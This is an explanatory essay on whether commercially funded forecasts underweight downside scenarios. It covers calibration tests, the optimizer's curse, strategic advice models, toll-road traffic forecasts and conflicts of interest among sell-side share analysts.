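# Do commercially funded forecasts underweight downside scenarios?

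## What it means to underweight the downside, and how to tell whether money is the cause

A forecast is commercially funded if how readers receive it affects what its maker or sponsor earns. For example, a bank's analyst publishes profit estimates for a company the bank wants as a client, or a consultant predicts traffic on a toll road for a consortium bidding to build it. Oil companies publish outlooks for oil demand, and AI companies publish estimates of what their systems will soon be able to do and what harm they might cause. The payer is whoever funds the work, whether the money comes as a fee or through other business that a pleasing forecast helps bring in.

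The usual complaint about commercially funded forecasts is that they give bad outcomes too little weight. This could be true in several ways, and the funding may have little to do with it, because planners tend to be optimistic whoever employs them and most kinds of experts tend to be overconfident.

### Three ways to give a bad outcome too little weight

Most numerical forecasts feature a central estimate. Usually it is a median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, or a mean, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. PetroWiki, a reference site for oil engineers, defines the "best estimate" as a median, a quantity with at least an even chance of being equalled or exceeded. The difference matters when the possible outcomes are lopsided. An oil field's output cannot fall below zero but can far exceed expectations, so its mean is higher than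 its median, and somewhat more than half of all fields should produce less than their mean estimate even when the estimates are unbiased.

Careful forecasters give a low and a high estimate as well as a central one. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, used a survey that asked American chief financial officers what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. The executives also gave a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures enclose an 80% range.

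Engineers label these figures P10, P50 and P90, but two conventions use P10 and P90 in opposite ways. Petroleum engineers usually define P90 as the quantity that the outcome has a 90% chance of exceeding (Moridis, 2020), so P90 is the low estimate and P10 the high one. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, follows this convention, and wind and solar engineers also write P90 for the low figure. Statisticians call the low figure P10. *Production Forecasting*, an article by Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues on Norwegian oil fields, contains both conventions. It notes that the official guidelines prefer P90 for the low estimate, then switches to P10 in a footnote. The term "low estimate" is safer, and means the value that the outcome should fall below only one time in ten.

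The simplest way to underweight the downside is to set the central estimate too high. A forecaster whose central estimates are too favourable on average has an optimism bias, whatever the motive.

A forecaster can also get the centre right but make the range too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that ranges people call 90% certain contain the true value as little as half the time. Overprecision can occur without optimism. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, analysed 14,800 forecasts from the survey of financial officers. The average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5.0%, so the executives were not optimistic on average. Yet their 80% ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time. The average range was 14.3 percentage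 points wide, but based on returns since 1950 it should have been about 40.

A forecaster can also leave a bad scenario out. A traffic forecast for a toll road might use sensible ranges for economic growth and fuel prices but leave out the possibility that the government widens the free road next to it. The stated range then covers only the outcomes that the forecaster's model can produce.

### What a hundred forecasts can show

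Suppose a firm has published 100 forecasts on unrelated questions, each with a low estimate that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below and a high estimate that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the firm is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply, about ten outcomes should fall below the low estimates, about ten above the high ones, and about eighty in between. These counts will vary a little by chance, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see sixteen or more outcomes below the low estimates only about 4% of the time, and twenty or more about 0.2% of the time.

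The table shows how each fault would change the count. The calculations assume that outcomes follow a bell curve, and they measure optimism in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The forecasts in the last row are sound except that they ignore a disaster, which always falls below the low estimate.

| Fault in the forecasts | Below the low estimate | Inside the range | Above the high estimate |
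|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Whole range too high by half a standard deviation | 22 | 74 | 4 |
| Range half as wide as it should be | 26 | 48 | 26 |
| Too high and too narrow | 44 | 43 | 13 |
| Ignores a disaster that strikes one time in ten | 19 | 72 | 9 |

Too many outcomes below the low estimate are a sign that the forecaster gave the downside too little weight, and the number above the high estimate helps to identify why. Plain optimism leaves too few outcomes above the high estimate, while overprecision leaves too many at both ends. An ignored disaster is harder to spot because the counts look like mild optimism. The clue is that some of the misses fall far below the range. If the disaster happens one time in fifty, the expected count below the low estimate rises only from ten to about twelve in a hundred forecasts, too small a rise to tell from bad luck. A good track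 record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has allowed for rare disasters, so someone has to read the forecast and check whether it includes them.

For counts like these, the forecasts have to be separate tests. Boutros and colleagues report that in the survey of early 2008, none of 280 financial officers gave a range that contained the following year's return. They all missed because the financial crisis caught all of them at once, so the result is much closer to one observation than to 280. A forecaster can also pass the test by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Statisticians prefer the narrowest range that still contains its stated share of outcomes, and *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) follows that standard.

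### Bad for whom?

A downside scenario is an outcome clearly worse than the central one, but an outcome can be worse for some people and not for others. If a toll road attracts far less traffic than its builders forecast, the investors lose money. BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau, adds that the public loses too, because money goes to a poor project and it becomes harder to raise private funds for better projects later. For a consultant who has already been paid, or a politician who wanted the road, the worse outcome may have been a sober forecast that kept the road from being built.

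An outcome can also be good for the payer and bad for everyone else. Decades of rising oil demand would benefit an oil producer but worsen climate change, so an outlook centred on that path is optimistic for the producer and pessimistic about the climate. A prediction that AI will soon do most office work may alarm office workers but please investors in the company that makes the AI. If payment biases forecasts, it should bias them towards whatever helps the payer, which may not be an optimistic forecast.

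### Recessions that almost nobody forecast

To tell whether money caused a forecaster to miss a disaster, we need to know how often forecasters with less money at stake miss disasters too. They miss nearly all recessions, at least.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and defines a recession as any year in which a country's output fell. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years were recessions, about 12%. The paper compares each year's outcome with two sets of predictions. One is Consensus Forecasts, a monthly average of private forecasters' predictions. The other comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which doesn't have to win customers for its forecasts but does answer to member governments and lends to some of them.

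In April of the year before a recession, the average private forecast predicted falling output in 5 of the 153 cases, and the IMF's forecast did so in 6. By October of that year, the counts were 14 and 17. By April of the recession year, each had predicted a little over half of the recessions. In October of the recession year, the private average still missed 35 and the IMF missed 40. Across 1,153 years without a recession, the earliest forecasts gave 8 false alarms from the private average and 14 from the IMF. In recession years, growth was on average 5.85 percentage points lower than the earliest forecasts from both the private forecasters and the IMF.

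A separate count by the economist Andrew Brigden, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), found a worse record for the IMF. By spring of the year in which each slump occurred, the IMF was projecting 111 of them, fewer than a quarter. These figures imply that Brigden counted many more recessions than the 153, which may explain the difference.

The same forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their predictions were about 1.5 points too low, which looks more like a pull towards the normal than optimism. An and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation. Forecasters may lack the information to see a recession coming. They may lack the incentive to predict one, since a wrong call may hurt their reputation more than a right one helps it. Or they may revise their views too slowly when news arrives. Because of the missed booms, An and colleagues lean somewhat towards missing information,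 though they do not claim to have settled it. The match between private and official forecasters counts against the idea that commercial funding explains much of the failure to predict recessions. It does not rule out incentives in general, because an IMF economist can fear embarrassment as much as a bank's economist does.

The study compares central estimates, which are a poor guide to how much weight a forecaster gives to the downside. A forecaster who reasonably believed that every year carried a 12% chance of recession would publish a positive growth forecast every time and miss all 153 recessions.

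Stated probabilities are a more direct measure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects them from US economists in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. A study of 16,559 forecasts from the survey found that the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed found a more mixed result in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). At horizons of one to two years, squared errors were two to four times as large as the economists' stated uncertainty implied, so their ranges should have been roughly 1.4 to 2 times as wide. At horizons under three quarters, the economists were, if anything, underconfident. The long-horizon estimates are rough, especially for inflation.

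Outright optimism also occurs without a commercial payer. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) found that recessions, budget trouble and difficulty in paying for imports and foreign debts were more likely in countries where the IMF had earlier expected too much growth. A commercially funded forecaster's failure to predict a crash therefore does not by itself show that money influenced the forecast. Testing for that influence requires comparing commercially funded forecasts with others.

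### Four comparisons

The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's compared forecast and actual traffic for 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. According to BITRE, first-year traffic averaged 0.77 of the forecast. The ratio stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 over the first five years, so a slow start doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The comparison shows that the forecasts were too high on average, but not why.

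To tell whether money is the cause, it helps to compare similar forecasts made for different payers. Roads allow a rough comparison, because a private toll road has to attract investors and a free road generally does not. In the Standard & Poor's research, the ratio of actual to forecast traffic was 0.76 for toll roads and 0.96 for toll-free ones. Robert Bain, who led that research, also compared the agency's toll roads with another team's collection of 183 mostly toll-free roads. The errors in the two collections had a similar spread, according to PPIAF (2022), an infrastructure advisory body, so the forecasts were about equally imprecise. But the toll-road forecasts tended to overestimate traffic, which Bain attributed to optimism bias.

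Commercial funding is a plausible reason that forecasts overestimate traffic more on toll roads than on free roads, but the tolls themselves are another. Predicting who will pay to use a road is harder than predicting who will use it free, and BITRE describes how the standard traffic models, which planners built for other purposes, handle prices badly. Overestimates were also more common in countries with no history of tolling, which suggests inexperience as much as greed. Sponsors of free roads also have reasons to exaggerate. PPIAF (2016) notes that public bodies competing for scarce funds overstate the benefits of projects, just as private bidders inflate traffic forecasts to win contracts. A cleaner test would compare assessments of the same thing, such as ratings of one bond by two agencies, one paid by the issuer and the other by investors.

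Comparing one forecaster's estimates before and after a change of payer removes differences in skill and temperament. But if an analyst's estimates for a company rise when the analyst's bank starts seeking its business, timing might still explain the rise. Companies often raise money when their prospects look good, which is also when banks seek their business. The comparison should therefore include analysts at banks with nothing to gain who cover the same company in the same months. If their estimates rise too, the cause was probably good news about the company. People also choose employers whose outlook they share, which complicates the comparison when a forecaster changes jobs.

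None of this shows whether a mistake is honest or deliberate. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) reserves the term "optimism bias" for honest mistakes and calls deliberate ones "strategic misrepresentation", which means shading a forecast on purpose to win approval, money or business. Comparing what forecasters believe in private with what they publish can tell the two apart. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". One remembered conversation is weak evidence, but *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) cites two studies, one British and one American, in which forecasters and managers talked about misstating figures on purpose.

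That work also makes an indirect case for deceit. The argument is that merely optimistic professionals would learn from decades of overruns, so optimism cannot be the main cause of errors that have not shrunk. Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman disputed the premise in a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg, and the survey of financial officers gives some reason to side with them. After a return fell outside their range, the executives widened the next one by only about 2 percentage points, and Boutros and colleagues estimate no widening by the ninth miss. These executives had regular feedback and no obvious reason to deceive anyone about the S&P 500. The parallel is imperfect, because their fault was overprecision rather than the optimism attributed to road builders, but it weakens the inference that forecasters who never learn must be lying. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that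 optimism and deliberate misstatement both contribute, and that misstatement matters more as the stakes and the pressure rise.

A difference between a forecaster's private estimates and published ones would be good evidence of shading. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that money had no influence, because payment can affect what forecasters believe as well as what they publish. A forecaster who has spent twenty years at a firm that promotes its optimists may sincerely believe every figure they publish.

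## How payment can bend a forecast

Payment can bias a forecast in at least five ways, only some of which involve forecasters publishing a view that differs from what they believe.

### Shading the figure on purpose

Suppose a consultant knows how busy a planned road will be and wants the client to build it slightly bigger than is best for the client. The consultant can inflate the estimate, but a client who suspects this will subtract something, and a consultant who expects the subtraction will add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the consultant can credibly tell the client only which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in.

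In the standard version of their model, the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser sees it. The adviser sends a message that the client cannot check, and faces no direct penalty for lying. The client then chooses an action. The client wants the action to equal the truth, while the adviser wants it to exceed the truth by an amount b that both know. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they wanted.

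The adviser cannot credibly report exact figures, because if the client took them at face value, the adviser would add b. Broad ranges can be credible because the adviser can lie only by claiming a higher range, which may push the client further than even the adviser wants. The client responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so the boundary plus b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) sets out the algebra. With N ranges, the lowest has a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which must be positive, so N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

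With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three. Their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cut-points are near 0.13 and 0.47. For a road that might carry up to 100,000 vehicles a day, the adviser can credibly report fewer than about 13,000, between 13,000 and 47,000, or more than 47,000. The client then plans for roughly 7,000, 30,000 or 73,000.

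This client's plans are right on average, because each plan is the average for its range, but the client still loses a good deal of information. By Jain and Roy's formula, the client's typical error is about 12,600 vehicles a day, compared with 28,900 with no advice and zero with an adviser who had no stake. The client also gets finer detail about bad news than about good news, because the adviser has little reason to invent bad news. The most favourable message covers more than half of the possibilities, so a client who hears it learns little about how far traffic might fall short of the plan. Once b reaches 0.25, the client learns nothing from the adviser.

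In the model, messages mean only what clients have learned to take them to mean. An adviser could write "80,000 vehicles" for every road in the top range, and a client who understood the adviser's incentives would still plan for 73,000. Inflated figures therefore don't prove that anyone was deceived. The people at risk are readers who don't know what the adviser stands to gain, such as small investors reading a prospectus, and there may be many of them. In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on the messages, than the theory predicts. Some advisers evidently distort their forecasts less than would benefit them, but trusting readers are more exposed to the advisers who don't hold back.

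If shading is the cause, the gap between the forecaster's private and published estimates should grow with the stake.

### Choosing the most favourable forecaster

A developer who needs a loan for a wind farm might ask three consultants to forecast its output and take the highest forecast to the bank. Suppose all three are honest and unbiased, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7%. The highest forecast will be too high seven times in eight, since it is too low only when all three are. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated that the highest of three such estimates exceeds the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, or about 6% in this example.

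The overestimate grows with the number of forecasts, though each additional forecast adds less. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the overestimate, which are 0.56 standard deviations for two estimates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With ten consultants, the developer's forecast would be about 11% too high.

The low estimate is biased too. If each consultant gives a sound low estimate, one that is too high only one time in ten, the low estimate in the developer's chosen forecast will be too high whenever at least one of the three is, which has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). The output would exceed the chosen consultant's high estimate only one time in a thousand. Over many wind farms, these error rates would look like gross optimism, yet an auditor who checked all of any one consultant's forecasts would find no fault, because the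 bias exists only among the forecasts that developers used.

In practice, consultants often share wind data and methods, which weakens the effect because picking the highest forecast does not select for errors they all make. If half the variance of each error came from a shared source, the 6% would fall to about 4%. But selection can also build up over time, because consultants whose methods happen to produce high forecasts will win more work and could come to dominate the field, even if everyone in it is sincere.

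### Choosing the most promising project

The same arithmetic applies when one honest forecaster assesses many projects and the developer builds the one with the best forecast. On average, the chosen project will fall short of its forecast even if every estimate was unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof by comparing the chosen project with the one that is truly best. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the best project's, because it was chosen for having the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best project's estimate exceeds its own. The best project's gap averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen project's gap averages zero or more.

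The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ, because the project with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. In Smith and Winkler's simulation of three projects whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the developer picks the best project 73% of the time but is still disappointed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

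Banks and ministries often set a minimum forecast return for projects instead of picking a single winner. Suppose the true returns on proposed toll roads average 8%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the errors in honest forecasts also have a standard deviation of 2 points. A road with a forecast return of 12% will then return 10% on average, because a forecast that far above the average is probably too high. A road with a forecast return of 4% would return 6% on average, but nobody builds it, so nobody observes that its forecast was too low.

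Part of the 23% shortfall in first-year traffic among Standard & Poor's toll roads could have arisen this way. How much is hard to estimate, because a road that was never built has no traffic to compare with its forecast. Smith and Winkler propose blending each estimate with what similar projects usually achieve, which in this example lowers 12% to 10%. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the figures for similar projects.

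All of this can happen without a commercial payer. A transport ministry that ranks free roads by forecast traffic will also find that the roads it picks carry less traffic than forecast. Commercial funding should make the problem worse only where private developers screen more projects than public ones do, or rely on noisier forecasts.

### Saying nothing

A forecaster with a gloomy view can also decline to publish it. The best-known evidence concerns share analysts. *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who together covered 3,774 companies. According to a summary of the findings by Stanford Graduate School of Business, *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), analysts started covering companies when their information was favourable and stopped when it turned unfavourable, so their last report rarely included the bad news.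 Return on equity, a measure of profitability, was higher at newly added companies than at those the analysts already covered. It was lower at the companies they dropped, and lower still at companies that none of them covered. Analysts also seemed slow to publish the bad news they did report, with a median of 127 days between downgrades and 98 days between upgrades.

Suppose nine analysts follow a company, and their honest profit forecasts scatter around the truth in a bell curve. If the three most pessimistic analysts stop publishing, readers lose the forecasts that described the downside, and the average of the remaining six will be about half a standard deviation too high. Those six will also lie closer together, so the analysts will appear to disagree less than they do.

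McNichols suggested several motives. Anyone might buy a share that an analyst recommends, but only current owners are likely to sell one that an analyst dislikes, so good news brings the broker more trades. The company's managers are also a source of information and may hire the analyst's bank. Lack of time could be another reason. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) starts from the premise that analysts with limited time strongly prefer to spend it on better-performing firms. Such analysts would fall silent about weak companies even if those companies had no business to offer, so silence alone doesn't show that payment caused it. Better evidence would be more silence where the forecaster's employer has more to lose.

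### Standing out from the crowd

Forecasters who sell their services need attention, and an average forecast attracts little. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information and whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on publicity. It measures accuracy by squared error and represents publicity as a prize shared among everyone who forecast the outcome exactly.

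Forecasters all publish the same figure, the mean, when only accuracy counts, but they spread out when only publicity counts. For example, 100 economists might agree that the chance of a recession next year is 12%, and each must forecast either recession or growth. In equilibrium, 12 forecast a recession and 88 forecast growth, because only that split gives each the same expected share of the prize. If fewer than 12 forecast a recession, someone forecasting growth could gain by switching. The split matches the true odds, even though all 100 economists think growth is more likely. When the possible outcomes are symmetric around the mean, the average forecast is unbiased.

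Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from being noticed, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Economists at industrial corporations, whose employers use the forecasts for planning, differed by 0.37. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. Independent forecasters may be more overconfident or simply hold more unusual views. But if publicity does matter, some commercially funded forecasters will give the downside too much weight. Laster and colleagues also describe a cruder incentive, in which journalists keep calling a forecaster known as a permanent optimist or pessimist, whether or not the predictions come true.

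### The direction of the bias

Publicity rewards extreme forecasts in either direction, but the other four routes should push forecasts towards whatever the payer wants. A company bidding for a wind farm wants the seller to believe a low output forecast, and if it picked the lowest of three honest forecasts, that one would understate output by about 6%. If commercial funding matters, forecasts of the same quantity should lean in opposite directions when the people behind them have opposite interests, a pattern that general human optimism gives no reason to expect.

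The yen is a good test because Japanese exporters gain when it falls and importers gain when it rises. *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (Ito, 1988) used yen–dollar forecasts collected from 44 companies twice a month from May 1985 to June 1987. On average, the companies expected the yen to rise 1.4% over the next month. Exporters expected 0.8% and importers 1.9%. Trading companies, which then earned more from imports than from exports, expected 2.0%. At longer horizons, importers' forecasts no longer differed significantly from the average, but exporters still expected a weaker yen than average and trading companies a stronger one.

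The yen actually rose by an average of 2.1% a month, so the importers' bias towards the outcome they wanted made their forecasts more accurate.

Ito called these "wishful expectations" and considered several causes. Companies might have been trying to influence the exchange rate, but one answer among 44 could hardly move the survey average, and the respondents' identities were secret. Some companies set an internal exchange rate to encourage their sales staff, which may have affected their answers. Companies may also have believed what they hoped. The study shows that forecasts can follow an employer's interest, but it doesn't show that a fee has the same effect, because none of the respondents was selling the forecast.

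Laster and colleagues looked for a similar bias in growth forecasts and found almost none. The forecaster's industry explained less than 1% of the differences in direction. The researchers caution that their categories did not separate firms that gain a lot from growth and firms that gain little, whereas Ito's exporters and importers had clearly opposite interests.

### What pulls forecasts back towards accuracy

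Forecasters also have commercial reasons to be right. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the client's distrust hurts the adviser as well as the client, and the adviser would be better off if the client could believe an exact figure. A reputation for honesty is therefore worth money, and McNichols thought analysts could not survive long without credibility.

Reputation best encourages accuracy when outcomes arrive quickly and clients track them. A growth forecast can be checked within about a year, but a toll road's traffic may take many years to develop, and by then the consultant has long been paid. Laster and colleagues distinguish intensive users of forecasts, who monitor performance closely and reward steady accuracy, from occasional users, who follow whoever did best last time.

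Repeat business encourages accurate forecasts only if the returning customer is the one who suffers from a bad one. A manufacturer that plans its factories around its own economist's figures wants them to be accurate. But a developer who needs loans for a series of projects has reason to return to the consultant whose figures satisfied the bank.

Informed clients can protect themselves by discounting what they read, but this may not help anyone else. McNichols speculated that analysts warn big fund managers by telephone before bad news becomes public, which would leave the published forecast as optimistic as before. Discounting also requires facts that the payer may not reveal. A bank that knows the developer asked three consultants can take 6% off the forecast. If the developer asked ten but mentioned only one, the bank should take off about 10%, but it could not learn this from the consultant's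 report.

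## Share analysts whose employers want the company's business

Sell-side analysts work for banks or brokers and publish profit forecasts, price targets and advice to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. Investors seldom pay for the research directly, so the employer has to recover its cost through other business, some of it with the companies the analysts cover. Analysts' forecasts are unusually easy to study because many analysts forecast the same company's profits, and often only some of them work for a bank that does business with it.

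### Who pays for the research

The most obvious payers are companies that issue shares, which pay banks large fees to underwrite the sale, meaning to organise it and find buyers. A company would rather hire a bank whose analyst views it favourably. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys of executives who took companies public in the 1990s. About three-quarters said that the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts. An internal Morgan Stanley memo described a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

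Trading commissions also give analysts a reason to favour good news because, as McNichols pointed out, fewer investors can act on advice to sell than on advice to buy. Investors can bet against a share they don't own by borrowing it and selling it. But *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) reports that such short sales made up only about 10% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 1994 to 2001. In the paper's data, the average analyst's employer earned 29% of its revenue from commissions and 14% from investment banking, which includes underwriting and advice on mergers.

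Company managers can also cut off the information that analysts rely on. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) cites evidence that managers complain about low ratings and have frozen out the analysts responsible. Shortly before a company reports its profits, however, managers prefer forecasts that are slightly too low, so that the company can beat them. An analyst who wants to stay on good terms with managers therefore has reason to rate the shares optimistically but forecast the next profit figure cautiously.

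### Analysts at the underwriting bank

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of the sale, analysts issued 214 new "buy" recommendations on these companies, 112 from the lead underwriter and 102 from other brokers. The table compares the shares' average performance with that of shares in companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another broker's analyst said "buy" |
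|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling. Investors who followed their advice earned 18 percentage points less over the next year than those who followed other analysts, a statistically significant difference. Investors seem to have partly allowed for this, since prices rose less over three days when the underwriter's analyst made the recommendation, although that difference could be due to chance.

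For 12 of the 14 largest banks, the shares that a bank recommended but had not underwritten did better than the shares of its own clients that it recommended. If the banks had judged both groups equally well, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Because this compares each bank's recommendations with its own, a difference in analyst quality between banks would not by itself explain the result.

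This does not prove that the analysts deliberately biased their advice. A company may choose the bank whose analyst values it most highly, and that analyst may have overrated it in good faith, like the consultant with the highest of three wind forecasts. One analyst at Salomon Brothers described turning down two deals for every one the bank did. By that account, the bank would have viewed its clients favourably before it took their money.

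Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals about the two explanations, and 23 blamed the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they reflect badly on their own trade. But respondents had to choose one explanation when both could be true, and they may have been repeating what they had read in the press.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found a milder bias when companies already on the stock market sold more shares. Underwriters' analysts gave these companies higher recommendations than other analysts did, but investors who followed their advice did no worse than those who followed other analysts. This result may differ from Michaely and Womack's because investors know less about newly listed companies. Lin and McNichols also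 stopped measuring returns once an analyst changed the recommendation or dropped the company.

Lin and McNichols did find one sign that underwriters' analysts softened their recommendations. Investors reacted about equally to "buy" recommendations from underwriters' analysts and from others, but a "hold" from the lead underwriter's analyst made the share price fall further than a "hold" from other analysts. If companies had merely chosen underwriters whose analysts already liked them most, investors should have discounted the "buy" recommendations too. Lin and McNichols concluded that investors expected underwriters' analysts to write "hold" when they meant "sell".

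Among Michaely and Womack's companies, the 63 that only the underwriter recommended had trailed companies of similar size by 18% on average two years after listing, while the 44 that only other brokers recommended were 45% ahead. These results seem to count against the argument that the conflict was useful. *Conflict or Credibility* proposes that biased research conveyed good inside information that companies could not safely publish themselves, because securities law would make them liable if it proved wrong. If so, an underwriter's recommendation should have been a good sign for a company's later share performance.

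### Banks that depend on deals

Companies may choose banks whose analysts already favor them. To avoid this problem, Agrawal and Chen measured the share of revenue that each analyst's employer earned from investment banking as a whole. A single analyst's opinion of one company hardly affects that share. They matched 110,493 recommendations from 1994 to 2003 to the revenues of 232 banks and brokers, then compared each analyst's rating with the median rating for the same company.

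The analysts rated companies above the median about 25.8% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in the employer's dependence on banking, about 12 percentage points of revenue, raised this to roughly 27.3%. A similar increase in dependence on commissions raised it only to about 26.0%. These effects are real but small, and hiring may explain part of them, since banks that depend on deals may hire people who are already optimistic.

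Investors seemed to know about the conflicts. When an analyst upgraded a share, its price rose less if the analyst's employer depended heavily on banking or commissions. When such an analyst downgraded a share, its price fell more, presumably because investors took criticism more seriously from someone with a reason to withhold it. The shares' performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the conflict, so investors had already allowed for it in the price.

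Large investors may have done most of the discounting. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared trades under $20,000, mostly by individuals, with trades over $50,000, mostly by institutions. The large traders corrected for the bias, especially in recommendations from underwriters' analysts, while the small traders did not. Accurate prices at least keep small investors from overpaying, but the advice still encourages purchases that the analyst may not believe in.

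It is less clear that flattering a company won banks new business. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, examined 16,625 American share and bond sales between December 1993 and June 2002. After allowing for banks' existing relationships with companies and analysts' career concerns, they found that aggressive recommendations did not help a bank win the job, and if anything hurt its chances. In later work, which Agrawal and Chen cite, the same researchers found that optimism did help banks win the junior role of co-manager when a commercial bank led the deal.

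Banks may still have pressed their analysts for praise in the mistaken belief that it won deals. They also had income from existing clients to protect. In a sample of 7,295 share sales, Lin and McNichols found that the lead underwriter of one sale led the company's next one 65% of the time and took at least a junior role 78% of the time. A critical report could put that income at risk even if praise did little to attract new clients.

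### Promotions and mergers

An analyst's career depends on what the employer considers good work. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokers from 1983 to 2000 and recorded who moved to more or less prestigious firms. The most accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate were 62% more likely to move down.

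Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Among equally accurate analysts, those who most often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. When analysts covered companies that their employer had underwritten, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less from 1996 to 2000, when technology shares rose sharply.

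Rewards like these can leave a bank with mostly sincere optimists, whose research will be biased even if nobody deliberately inflates a number. Hong and Kubik mention that Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. Cohen's valuation models could not justify company managers' projections, which Blodget readily followed.

Competition seems to limit the bias. In *Competition and Bias*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) studied 15 mergers between brokers from 1980 to 2005. If both brokers had an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm usually needed only one. Analysts normally choose which companies to follow, but here the company lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Hong and Kacperczyk compared these companies with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and analyst coverage, before and after each merger.

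The affected companies lost one analyst on average, and the average profit forecast became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price. For a $50 share, that is about 7 cents of profit per share, on top of a typical overestimate of about $1.40. The effect was about 39 cents on a $50 share for companies that five or fewer analysts had covered, and too small to distinguish from zero for companies that more than twenty had covered.

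The result for the average forecast is only weakly significant, but forecasts by analysts at other firms shifted almost as much, and that result is stronger. Ordinary optimism doesn't explain why those analysts would become more hopeful because a rival elsewhere lost a job. Hong and Kacperczyk explain the shift by arguing that any one analyst might publish the bad news and force the others to follow. They cite Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its subprime mortgages. More than twenty analysts already covered the bank, so having many competitors did not guarantee an early warning.

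### High recommendations and beatable profit forecasts

Analysts' excess optimism about their employers' clients is mostly limited to long-term growth. If they simply liked those clients too much, their other forecasts should be too high as well. Lin and McNichols found that underwriters' analysts forecast long-term profit growth about 0.56 percentage points higher than other analysts did, but their forecasts for the current and following year were generally no higher. In a companion study, Agrawal and Chen also found that conflicts affected long-term growth forecasts but not short-term profit forecasts. They suggest that analysts hesitate to exaggerate a figure that the company will publish within months.

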